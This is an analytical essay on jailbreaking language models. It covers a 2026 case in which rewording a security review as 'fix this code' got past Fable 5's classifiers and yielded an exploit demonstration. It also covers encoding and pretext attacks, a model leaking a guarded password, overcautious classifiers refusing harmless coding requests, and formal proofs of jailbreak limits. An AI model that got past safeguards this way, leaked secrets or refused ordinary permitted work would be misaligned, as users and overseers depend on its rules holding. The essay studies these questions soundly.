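The US government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 was about a request that both attackers and defenders make. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic says this model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with deliberately overcautious classifiers.

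Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past those classifiers. Anthropic showed their paper to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 would not review this code for security issues, but it responded to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works.

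These scripts are the difficult part because a test that shows a flaw is gone usually has to do whatever used to trigger it. The same test can demonstrate an attack if someone runs it on a computer that still has the flaw. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Moussouris said this was "not a guardrail bypass" and that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the researchers had got past one of Anthropic's rules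 but gained nothing that attackers didn't already have.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. More than a hundred security experts also asked the government to withdraw its order, according to Techzine, but Moussouris noted that the colleagues who signed an open letter with her had not read the paper.

### The government's case

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

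Officials regarded the jailbreak as far more serious than Moussouris did. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who publicly defended the order, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. Semafor's headline gives one specific worry behind the order: *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

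The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the order. Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said the government had called at 1 p.m., demanded that it take both models down within 90 minutes, and given no details of the threat. Another source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

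The government had a reasonable general point that a company selling a model should not be the only judge of how dangerous its failures are, and that officials can't wait for an attack on a power grid to find out. A short suspension would make sense if they had evidence that the method worked well beyond the examples in Amazon's paper. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

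Other facts make the order harder to defend. When the committee asked who had analysed the risks, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Rozenshtein wrote that the government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If weaker models could find the same flaws, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from getting that help.

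### How access returned

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to warn it promptly about significant jailbreaks. In a letter seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

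This settlement gave ordinary users less control. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". A programmer who can't get a bug fixed has the kind of legitimate, unmet want that Altman blamed for jailbreaking. More programmers may be in that position as models get better at security work.

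Deciding by who is asking, as with Mythos 5, seems a more promising way to meet such wants. An organisation that has passed a check can get exploit code with a request that would be refused if it came from a stranger. This handles the case that Kim and colleagues' output filter can't, where the useful answer is also the dangerous one. But it works only for companies that Anthropic and the government have time to vet. Someone who maintains a free program alone in their spare time is unlikely to be among them, and may well try rewording the request to get past a refusal.

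## The claim that smarter models would recognise jailbreaks

Someone who rewords a refused request is relying on the model not to recognise it. A perceptive enough model would recognise it. If so, jailbreaks should fade as models improve, without developers having to fix each one or loosen their rules.

In December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said in *State of Jailbreaks* that when he was first getting into the field, people thought slightly smarter models might "understand the situation well enough" that nobody could get harmful information out of them. He didn't say who had thought so. A month earlier, Nolan (2025) had also described the idea as an existing assumption in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, and reported that new research from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford undermined it.

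First-hand predictions from 2022 to 2024 are much harder to find. The claim is known mainly from people who later recalled others believing it, so hardly anyone can be held to it. It is still worth examining because researchers can test whether smarter models are better at recognising jailbreaks.

### What Jan Leike said in 2023

Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, treated recognising jailbreaks as an open problem and didn't predict that smarter models would do it. In July 2023 he told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that an earlier OpenAI model had learned to follow instructions in many languages from training almost entirely in English. Refusals carried over less well, since a bit of role play could get ChatGPT to help with a crime. He didn't know why and thought nobody else did. He hoped other researchers would study, among other problems, whether GPT-4 could say "Oh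 yeah, I'm being jailbroken" when someone tried to jailbreak it.

That summer, Wiblin interviewed Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and asked him whether more capable models would be more aligned in general, given that GPT-4 was more aligned than GPT-3.5. The question, which came from a listener, was close to the claim that smarter models would recognise jailbreaks. Leike said, "I don't think at all we should bet on that trend continuing." People could still jailbreak GPT-4, he said, and its worst behaviour was in some sense worse because it was more capable. He also said that in machine learning some things improve for a while as models grow and then deteriorate.

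Leike came nearest to the claim when he said that aligned systems "wouldn't let themselves be misused if they can help it". But an aligned system is one that its developers have already given the right goals. Earlier in the conversation, he and Wiblin had distinguished between a model understanding what people want and caring about it. Leike thought that language models were making good progress on understanding, and that getting them to care was the main problem.

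To resist a jailbreak that disguises a request, a model has to work out what the user is asking for, recognise that a rule applies, and follow the rule. Greater intelligence helps with the first step, but whether it helps with the other two depends on what the developer has trained the model to do.

### What o1-preview's score of 84 measured

The best evidence for the claim came from OpenAI on 12 September 2024, when it released o1-preview, a model trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) said that on one of its hardest jailbreak tests, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 22. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives fuller results and identifies the test as StrongREJECT, a published benchmark.

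| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests, safe answers | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Jailbreaks and other hard cases, safe answers | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Jailbreaks collected from people, score out of 100 | 77 | 96 |
| StrongREJECT, score out of 100 | 22 | 84 |
| OpenAI's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, answered | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| XSTest, a public set of such requests, answered | 92.4% | 97.6% |

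The StrongREJECT score reflects only the most harmful tenth of the jailbreak attempts, as OpenAI (2025) later explained. An automatic grader rates how bad each answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The average badness of that tenth was 0.78 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for o1-preview, a fall of 79%. A model that resisted nine attacks in ten but gave in completely to the tenth would get the worst possible result. The test is therefore stricter than one that averages over all attacks, and closer to what an attacker can achieve by choosing the method that works best. OpenAI also gave the score for both models, which it had not done with its 82% figure for GPT-4.

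The last two rows of the table most strongly support the claim about recognition. A developer can make a model harder to jailbreak by teaching it to refuse anything suspicious, as Anthropic apparently did with role play in Claude v1.3. But o1-preview also refused fewer harmless requests. As an example of the kind of question in XSTest, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* gives how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. A model that gets better at answering these questions while giving fewer harmful answers has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

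The results are limited because StrongREJECT applies a fixed library of techniques that nobody adjusts after a refusal. The gains also varied widely by subject. Unsafe answers fell by about 90% for exploitative sexual content but by only about 35% for severe harassment. A general improvement in perceptiveness might have produced more even gains, though OpenAI's rules may be clearer for one category than the other.

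A bigger difficulty is that o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in both capability and safety training. It scored 73.3% against GPT-4o's 50.6% on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions. It had also been through a new kind of safety training, which OpenAI credited for its better resistance to jailbreaks. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much a smarter model would have gained from the old training.

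### Training a model to reason over a written policy

OpenAI described the new method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Under the older method, trainers ranked answers and the model had to infer the rules from the rankings. Under the new one, according to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI teaches the model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

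The training has two stages. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has seen no safety examples. It gives this model a set of requests, each with the relevant part of the policy attached, and the model writes out its reasoning about the policy followed by an answer. OpenAI keeps the good examples, removes the policy text from the requests, and trains the model on the result. Since the requests no longer include the policy, the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to apply it.

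In the second stage, the model answers more requests, and a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers. Training on these scores reinforces whatever reasoning leads to answers that follow the policy.

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach "may apply to AGI and beyond"* describes an example from OpenAI's research in which a user asked in encrypted text for help with something illegal. The new model decoded the message, worked out which rules an answer would break, and declined. GPT-4 could also read encoded requests but had often answered them.

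A likely reason is that reasoning lets the model write out the hidden request in plain language, which is the kind of text its safety training covered. A model that answers the encoded message directly never produces that text.

This is very close to what people are said to have expected from smarter models. But OpenAI had to write the policy, generate the examples and run the training. GPT-4's ability to decode messages had not been enough.

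The method does not work every time. OpenAI used it on all its o-series reasoning models, including o3, which it tested in the summer of 2025 alongside other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. o3 resisted most attacks, and its failures were mainly on encoded requests, a few translations into low-resource languages, and some combinations of techniques. One successful prompt encoded the request and told the model to open cheerfully, avoid common refusal phrases and answer in an unusual format. Wei and colleagues had published combinations of the same techniques two years earlier. The harm in this case was slight, because o3 produced only a list of four-word tips for persuading someone that poaching is harmless.

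OpenAI's own forecasts were cautious. In September 2024 it reported evidence of "reasoning capability directly benefiting model robustness" and said it expected reasoning to improve its ability to align models with human values. This is the closest thing to a first-hand statement of the claim from before 2025, but OpenAI gave no date or threshold and was mostly describing a result it already had. The co-founder in The Decoder's headline said only that the approach "may" apply to much more advanced systems.

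### Giving the same model more time

The simplest way to separate the effect of reasoning from that of training is to keep the model the same and vary how long it reasons. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let the models use more inference-time compute, the computing power used to answer a question, for reasoning, whatever the form of the attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

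More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded often fell towards zero as the models used more computing power to reason. This is better evidence for the claim than the score of 84, because each model's weights, and therefore its training, stayed the same.

The researchers also reported "important exceptions", including settings in which more reasoning didn't help, and they devised new attacks aimed at reasoning models. Their result doesn't show what effect reasoning would have without safety training, since OpenAI had already trained o1-preview on its rules and how to reason about them.

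In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they controlled how much reasoning the models did. But if an attacker could read the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

A model may work through part of a forbidden answer in its reasoning before deciding not to give it. If each reasoning step had an independent 1% chance of containing something useful to an attacker, the chance of at least one such step would be about 10% over ten steps and about 63% over 100, even if the final answer were always a refusal.

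OpenAI chose not to show users the raw reasoning of its o1 models. It wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it didn't want to train the models to make their reasoning presentable. Hiding the reasoning helps only if users can't extract it, and in August 2026 researchers reported extracting it from models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) most directly addresses whether extra reasoning can replace training. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. The experiments support this. Extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for instance from adversarial training, and model size didn't explain the results. The paper calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

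If this is right, reasoning makes safety training more effective but can't replace it, so a developer who has done little safety training should expect little benefit from reasoning. The paper therefore recommends at least light training on attacks to get more benefit from the computing power used for reasoning.

### How new abilities help attackers

Wei and colleagues had argued in 2023 that making models larger would not be enough. Their comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 shows gains and losses from the same step up in ability. Three of the attacks that worked well on the weaker model did much worse on GPT-4:

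- A role-play prompt that also demands a rant fell from 97% to 50%.
- An attack through the system prompt fell from 88% to 53%.
- A request for an answer in short words fell from 69% to 22%.

An encoding attack that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read succeeded 3% of the time on that model and 34% of the time on the more capable one. Splitting up the sensitive words in a request also needed the more capable model, as did combining several techniques. An attacker who could pick the best method for each request succeeded on all 32 requests with either model.

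They expected this to continue. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in one simple letter-substitution cipher, but they suggested that GPT-5 might. Each new ability can also combine with the old ones, so the number of possible attacks grows much faster than the number of abilities.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which it called safety-capability parity. A filter that can't read an encoding, for example, can't flag a harmful request written in it. Deliberative alignment can be seen as an attempt at parity, because the model that decodes the request also applies the policy. OpenAI's results are therefore compatible with the paper's argument that scale alone would not solve the problem.

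In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025), Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues described a family of attacks that get stronger as models get better at understanding paraphrases and codes. When they tried one of these attacks on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, the larger models were less safe.

That result covers three models from one family and 50 harmful prompts, and it arose partly because the smallest model couldn't follow even harmless questions in the disguised form. A model can't help with a request it doesn't understand. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that Anthropic's Claude 4 models seemed to resist some requests in rare languages only because they didn't understand them. This protection disappears as models improve, so a developer may see resistance to a disguise fall when a new model first learns to read it, then recover once safety training covers the disguise.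 Goldstein and colleagues thought guardrails could protect against these attacks if improved along with the models.

### What a weak correlation can show

Davies had data on many models from a competition that his institute ran with Gray Swan. He plotted each model's resistance to attack against its GPQA score. More capable models tended to do slightly better, but he said the differences were small compared with the roughly 40-fold gain in his team's timings, a gain he credited to targeted work by companies.

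The talk's written summary gives an R² of 0.097 for the relationship between GPQA scores and robustness. This means that a straight line fitted to the two accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Using that line to predict a model's robustness would give a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing the average for every model.

The figure supports Davies's main point, that raw capability was not the main difference between robust and fragile models. But it doesn't show that capability has no effect. Suppose two companies each release three models, which score 50, 60 and 70 on a science test. The first company works hard on safety, and its models score 80, 85 and 90 for robustness. The second does less, and its models score 55, 60 and 65. Within each company, ten more points in science come with five more points of robustness. Yet R² for all six models together is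 0.096, almost the same as in the competition, because the 25-point gap between the companies accounts for most of the variation.

The bias can also run the other way, because rich companies can afford both the most capable models and the most safety work. Capability and robustness would then be positively correlated even if capability contributed nothing to robustness.

The correlation could also be due to chance. One this weak needs about 40 models to be statistically significant. GPQA is also a narrow measure, and Davies called it flawed. It tests knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, which is a different skill from noticing that a stranger's story is implausible. The plot covers only models that existed in 2025, so someone could still argue that much smarter models, not yet built, will recognise jailbreaks. This is hard to refute, but unless the prediction specifies how capable those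 models must be, no result could prove it wrong.

Comparisons that hold capability constant are more informative. Davies's team took about 30 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological misuse as for other harmful content. If the model's resistance had come mainly from its general understanding of the situation, the two times should have been much closer.

A more capable model can even do worse than its predecessor. In SecureBio's tests, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a kind of request that GPT-6 Astra had refused, though it was presumably no less able to understand what the requests were for.

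### When seeing through the trick is not enough

When OpenAI tested its own and Anthropic's models in 2025, Claude Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password in one test but still revealed it. The model had instructions to guard the password and to say nothing to anyone who didn't supply it. A user asked it to repeat its instructions. In its reasoning, the model identified the request as a classic case of social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving up a secret, and concluded that it should reveal nothing. It then quoted the password while explaining that the user's message didn't match it.

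This was a single failure, and the Claude models resisted most such attempts. Opus 4 had a perfect score on the easier of OpenAI's two tests of guarding a secret. But the failure does show that a model can understand the situation correctly and still give a bad answer.

Other attacks contain no visible trick for the model to recognise. In another test, OpenAI told seven model configurations to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving them the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. All seven resisted the sillier pretexts, such as a Tutor of the Month award that let the winner break the rules for a day. Believable stories worked much better, especially those that suggested authority or urgency. In the most effective one, which fooled six of the seven configurations, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching.

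An intelligent person might believe that claim too, because it could be true. A colleague and a student who hasn't done the homework could both type the same words. The same difficulty arises with the supposed owner of a chemical factory in the December 2022 discussion, and with a programmer who asks a model to fix some code. Greater intelligence helps a model decode a cipher or notice an absurd story, but it can't supply facts about the user that are missing from the conversation.

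The models' ranking in the tutoring test doesn't follow capability either. Claude Sonnet 4 did far better with reasoning off than Anthropic's larger model, Opus 4, did with reasoning on, which OpenAI called "arguably surprising". OpenAI's reasoning models also did very well, and better than its models without reasoning, so reasoning may help under one company's training and not under another's.

The position of the rule also made a difference. When OpenAI included a separate developer message, o3's score rose above 0.98 out of 1, and the score of GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, rose above 0.75. Both scores improved without either model becoming more capable.

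## The claim that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of 2024

In June 2024, David Dalrymple predicted on Twitter that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of the year. Dalrymple, better known as davidad, was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds research. Altman, Brockman and the forum participants of December 2022 had given no dates for their predictions.

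He said a new paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), had made him willing to say this publicly, so he may already have been leaning that way. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson worked on both this paper and the automated attack of July 2023, after which Kolter said there was no obvious solution.

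Zou and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 8B with nine kinds of attack and a set of plain harmful requests. On average, the ordinary model gave harmful answers 38.1% of the time. Circuit breakers reduced this to 3.8%, and a version called Cygnet, which added related methods, reduced it to 0.8%. In the results available that June, Cygnet failed only against an attack that directly alters the numbers a model converts its prompt into, which an ordinary customer can't do.

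There was also reason to expect circuit breakers to protect against new attacks. Adversarial training has to anticipate the attacker's inputs, which vary endlessly, while circuit breakers need examples only of harmful outputs. Whatever the attack, the model still has to write the harmful answer step by step, and the training can interrupt it at any step. If this worked as hoped, developers could stop patching variants one at a time, although they would still need a good definition of harmful output. By late July, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had reached a 100% success rate against models with circuit breakers, but they assumed an attacker with far more access than a chatbot user has.

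### A betting market on the prediction

John David Pressman turned davidad's prediction into a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Pressman's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024) paraphrases davidad's definition of "solved", under which a company must be reasonably certain that it could offer a model with dangerous capabilities through an API and "reliably expect those capabilities not to be elicited by users".

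This standard is less strict than it first appears, because it covers only dangerous capabilities and doesn't require proof that no jailbreak exists. A model that swears on request could still meet it. But it is much stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had promised by then.

Pressman added "in principle" because he doubted that companies would adopt a solution immediately, since the failures of current models did little damage and users disliked heavy restrictions. A method could count even if no product used it. Testing products couldn't settle that question, so he relied on expert opinion. The answer would be yes if three people of davidad's standing said publicly, before the end of the year, that jailbreaks had been solved in principle. They needed relevant expertise and a reputation for balanced judgement, and Pressman would decide who qualified. davidad's own tweet didn't count,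 because it was a forecast.

Pressman listed nine people who would qualify, including Jan Leike, davidad and Pressman himself. Charles Foster, who had bet on no, pointed out that the list was open-ended and that Pressman and davidad had both bet on yes. If both endorsed a solution, they would need only one more person. Pressman offered to sell his shares and stop betting. He also promised to publish a full explanation if he counted his own endorsement, and said that having to hunt for exactly three people who agreed would be a bad sign. Foster was satisfied and kept his bet. Another person on the list had been about to bet on no but stayed out to avoid a conflict of interest.

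Even with honest judges, the rule measured what experts were willing to say in public. A working method would not have qualified if few experts had examined it. Approval from three experts in December would have been enough, even if somebody broke the method in January. Such premature approval was a real concern with circuit breakers, because outsiders needed several weeks to test them properly.

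Foster also asked whether a company could meet the definition by banning anyone who tried to jailbreak its model. Someone, apparently Pressman, replied that people in AI safety usually reject this solution because a single working jailbreak might let an attacker get catastrophic information from a superintelligent model. This person didn't much believe in that scenario but thought it was a reasonable test, since jailbreaks mattered mostly if it was true. Someone else linked to a proposal from Redwood Research for managing misuse without perfectly robust models and noted that it would probably require companies to check who their customers were.

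In September the discussion turned to models that refuse too much. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and also co-wrote the circuit breakers paper, reported that three models remained unbroken in a jailbreaking contest with about 500 registrants, run by the company Gray Swan. All three used circuit breakers and related methods. Adam Karvonen replied that the Cygnet models also refused to explain how to grow roses, and that the contest should score helpfulness too. Foster thought a useless model should not count as a solution. Pressman agreed, and said people had to be able to use the model much as they used ChatGPT.

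*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a short investigation from July 2024, had already measured this problem. With circuit breakers, a model's refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%. Those prompts were designed to look suspicious, so the model would refuse everyday requests less often. Zou and colleagues had reported almost no loss of general ability. Both findings can be true because ordinary ability tests contain few questions that look dangerous.

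On 17 December 2024, the market's probability of a yes was 4%. That month Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the nine people on Pressman's list, included a section on jailbreaks in *AI #95*, an issue of his newsletter. The section's subtitle, "If at first you don't succeed, jiggle a bit and try again", suggests he was not about to declare the problem solved.

davidad's prediction was wrong, since the UK AI Security Institute was still breaking every model it tried a year later. Anthropic's prototype classifiers, which had withstood two months of attacks by invited participants, probably came closest to meeting his definition. But they refused too many harmless requests, which would have disqualified them under Pressman's rules, and Anthropic didn't publish the result until after the deadline.

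### What Hendrycks expected

Hendrycks was more careful than davidad. Shortly before the circuit breakers paper came out, he wrote on an online forum, where he posts as Dan H, that robustness for language models was "much more tractable" than he had thought. After it came out, he wrote that robustness to jailbreaks was "looking easier than expected" and that this was affecting his priorities. But he denied that he or his co-authors had ever claimed jailbreaks were "solved once and for all". They had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week of trying. They had also invited well-known jailbreakers to attack the model, and he said the jailbreakers had a very hard time.

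He compared this with image recognition, where he thought progress on robustness was extraordinarily slow. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. Willison (2024) quoted him that September as saying that defenders of image classifiers had a very simple objective, to label each picture correctly, and still struggled to find defences that worked, despite thousands of papers.

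Hendrycks and Carlini could each point to a real difference between jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers. An attacker has to change only one decision to fool an image classifier, but a jailbreaker has to get a model to write a whole harmful answer, which gives the defence more chances to intervene. But people disagree about which answers are harmful, while an image's label is either right or wrong. The results since 2024 support Hendrycks on the narrow subjects that companies have chosen to defend, and Carlini on nearly everything else.

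On the Manifold page, Hendrycks said that resistance to single prompts was looking promising, but that resistance to attacks spread over several turns of conversation still had to be achieved by the end of the year. Another participant invited someone who doubted the market's price, apparently Hendrycks, to bet. He declined, saying he would rather work on things that might have large benefits than refine probabilities, so he gave no probability that could be scored against the outcome.

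### Roger's probabilities

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, gave numbers. In a forum post responding to the circuit breakers paper, he argued that people should wait for outsiders to test the method before getting excited. He suspected that probing, which uses a small classifier to check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful content, would work just as well.

| Roger's forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
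|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made probes can match or beat circuit breakers | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| An automated attack runs four times faster if it can add text before the request as well as after it | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| Someone finds a good jailbreak for the public version of Cygnet within three months | 0.5 | Disputed | 0.25 either way |
| Someone finds a good jailbreak for an open-source version of Cygnet within three months | 0.8 | Not settled | 0.04 or 0.64 |
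| An automated attack works at least as well on probes as on circuit breakers | 0.8 | Not settled | 0.04 or 0.64 |
| A year later, no AI lab uses anything closer to circuit breakers than to probing and adversarial training | 0.7 | Not settled | 0.09 or 0.49 |

About a month after Roger's post, Zou and colleagues released their code and new results for probes. The probes did much better than the older defences in the paper but significantly worse than circuit breakers. Roger spent a day running his own experiments and marked his forecast about probes as wrong. This was a strict judgement, because he had allowed six months for somebody to find a good enough probe, and he still thought the two methods would perform equally well if people put equal effort into both. He also found that adding text before the request gave the attack no significant advantage.

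Squared error is a common way to score forecasts. Take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. For the forecasts with known outcomes, the sum is:

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74

Roger's average is 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have gotten by answering 50% to every question. But two forecasts are far too few to judge him by, and a good forecaster's 70% predictions should fail three times in ten.

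The forecasts about Cygnet have more bearing on davidad's prediction, but they are harder to score. Somebody reportedly jailbroke Cygnet within 24 hours of its release. A commenter on Manifold, probably Hendrycks, objected that this person had access to the model for weeks before the release. Earlier access would make the jailbreak less impressive without changing whether it existed, but Roger had asked for a "good" jailbreak and hadn't defined "good". This forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not it came true, so including it gives an average of 0.99 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Adding the forecast about an open-source Cygnet would give 1.03 ÷ 4, or 0.26, if it came true, and 1.63 ÷ 4, or 0.41, if it did not.

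Hendrycks, one of the method's inventors, objected that the critic's forecast of an 80% chance of a jailbreak within three months was too favourable to the method. It left a 20% chance that nobody would find one in that time, which he said would be "the most amazing advance in robustness ever". He would have called it a tremendous advance if the community had taken more than a day to find one. Both he and the critic were far less confident than davidad.

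davidad gave no probability of his own. If "expected" meant anything above 50%, his squared error was more than 0.25. If he was 90% sure, it was 0.81.

### Bad behaviour that training makes rare

Some researchers had argued that a complete defence was impossible, in which case no deadline would have been long enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, published such a proof 14 months before davidad's prediction. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

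P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities the bad and good components would give it, and α is the bad component's share before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small.

The proof assumes that α is above zero, however slightly, that the bad component behaves badly on average whatever the prompt, and that its text differs from the good component's by at least a certain amount per sentence. This amount, called β, measures how strongly a typical bad sentence suggests that the bad component produced it.

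An attacker can then write a prompt in the bad component's style. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by roughly e^β, because the model continues in whatever style best fits the text so far. The odds start at about α, so they become even after about (1/β) log(1/α) sentences. A little more text makes bad behaviour nearly certain. Wolf and colleagues proved that a prompt of the following length is enough, where ε is how far short of the bad component's behaviour the attacker is willing to stop:

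(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the attacker needs 4.9 sentences. If the developer makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs 6.3. Generating 1,000 answers to each prompt and showing the user only the best-behaved one would also add just 1.4 sentences to the original 4.9. The required length grows with the logarithm of the developer's success, so even very large improvements in training lengthen the attack only slightly.

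Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. Nobody can extract a real model's bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave disagreeably and used its text as the prompt. The original model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences of this prompt, roughly as the formula predicted. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text in total, because each refusal adds well-behaved text to what the model reads next.

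Wolf and colleagues also compared the model with a version that had no safety training, and found that β was about five times smaller in that version. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit, because a model that has learned to separate good from bad behaviour more sharply needs less text to identify which one is in the prompt.

This proof is more worrying for insults than for weapons, because a disagreeable model is all an attacker needs to get insults, while a model writing in a villain's style still has to know how to make the weapon. The proof also doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero. Circuit breakers were an attempt at something similar, because a model that breaks down whenever it starts a harmful answer has no component that stays harmful under every prompt. Wolf and colleagues suggested that limiting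 prompt length might help in theory, but with numbers like those above, the limit would have to be about five sentences, and few customers would pay for a chatbot that restricted.

### Harmful answers that remain possible

Su, Kempe and Ullrich published another proof in *Mission Impossible* in August 2024, two months after davidad's prediction. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. Any harmful concept has many possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The proof assumes that safety training makes the harmful answers less likely but not impossible.

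They count a query as a jailbreak if it raises the total probability of harmful answers to a small threshold, *p*. An attacker who reaches the threshold needs about 1/*p* tries to get one harmful answer. If *p* is 0.1%, that is about 1,000 tries, and a model that refuses the other 999 times still counts as jailbroken.

Su and colleagues then assume that the attacker can shift the model's answer probabilities towards the harmful ones by a certain distance. They proved that the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least:

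1 − γ(1 − Φ(*a*))

This is a probability over the models that training might have produced, not one attacker's chance of success per attempt. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns *a* into a number between 0 and 1. That number gets closer to 1 if the attacker can shift the probabilities further, or if harmful answers outnumber safe ones by more. γ measures how strongly training favors models so safe that a shift of this size can't make them harmful.

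The strength of the guarantee depends on γ. Suppose Φ(*a*) is 0.98. If γ is 1, at least 98% of the possible models can be jailbroken. If γ is 10, the guarantee falls to 80%, and if γ is 50, it falls to zero. Developers try to make γ large. Su and colleagues think they are unlikely to succeed, because there are vastly more ways to write a harmful answer than there are safe answers that people can write for training. But the number of possible answers doesn't determine how likely they are, and a model could put almost all of its probability on a few standard refusals. The proof also assumes the attacker's strength rather than deriving it, so it doesn't show how much work a jailbreak would take.

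The paper's title therefore overstates its theorem. Su and colleagues also list limitations, including that whether a concept is harmful depends on culture and law, and that the proof covers only single prompts. Hendrycks thought longer conversations were the part developers still had to solve.

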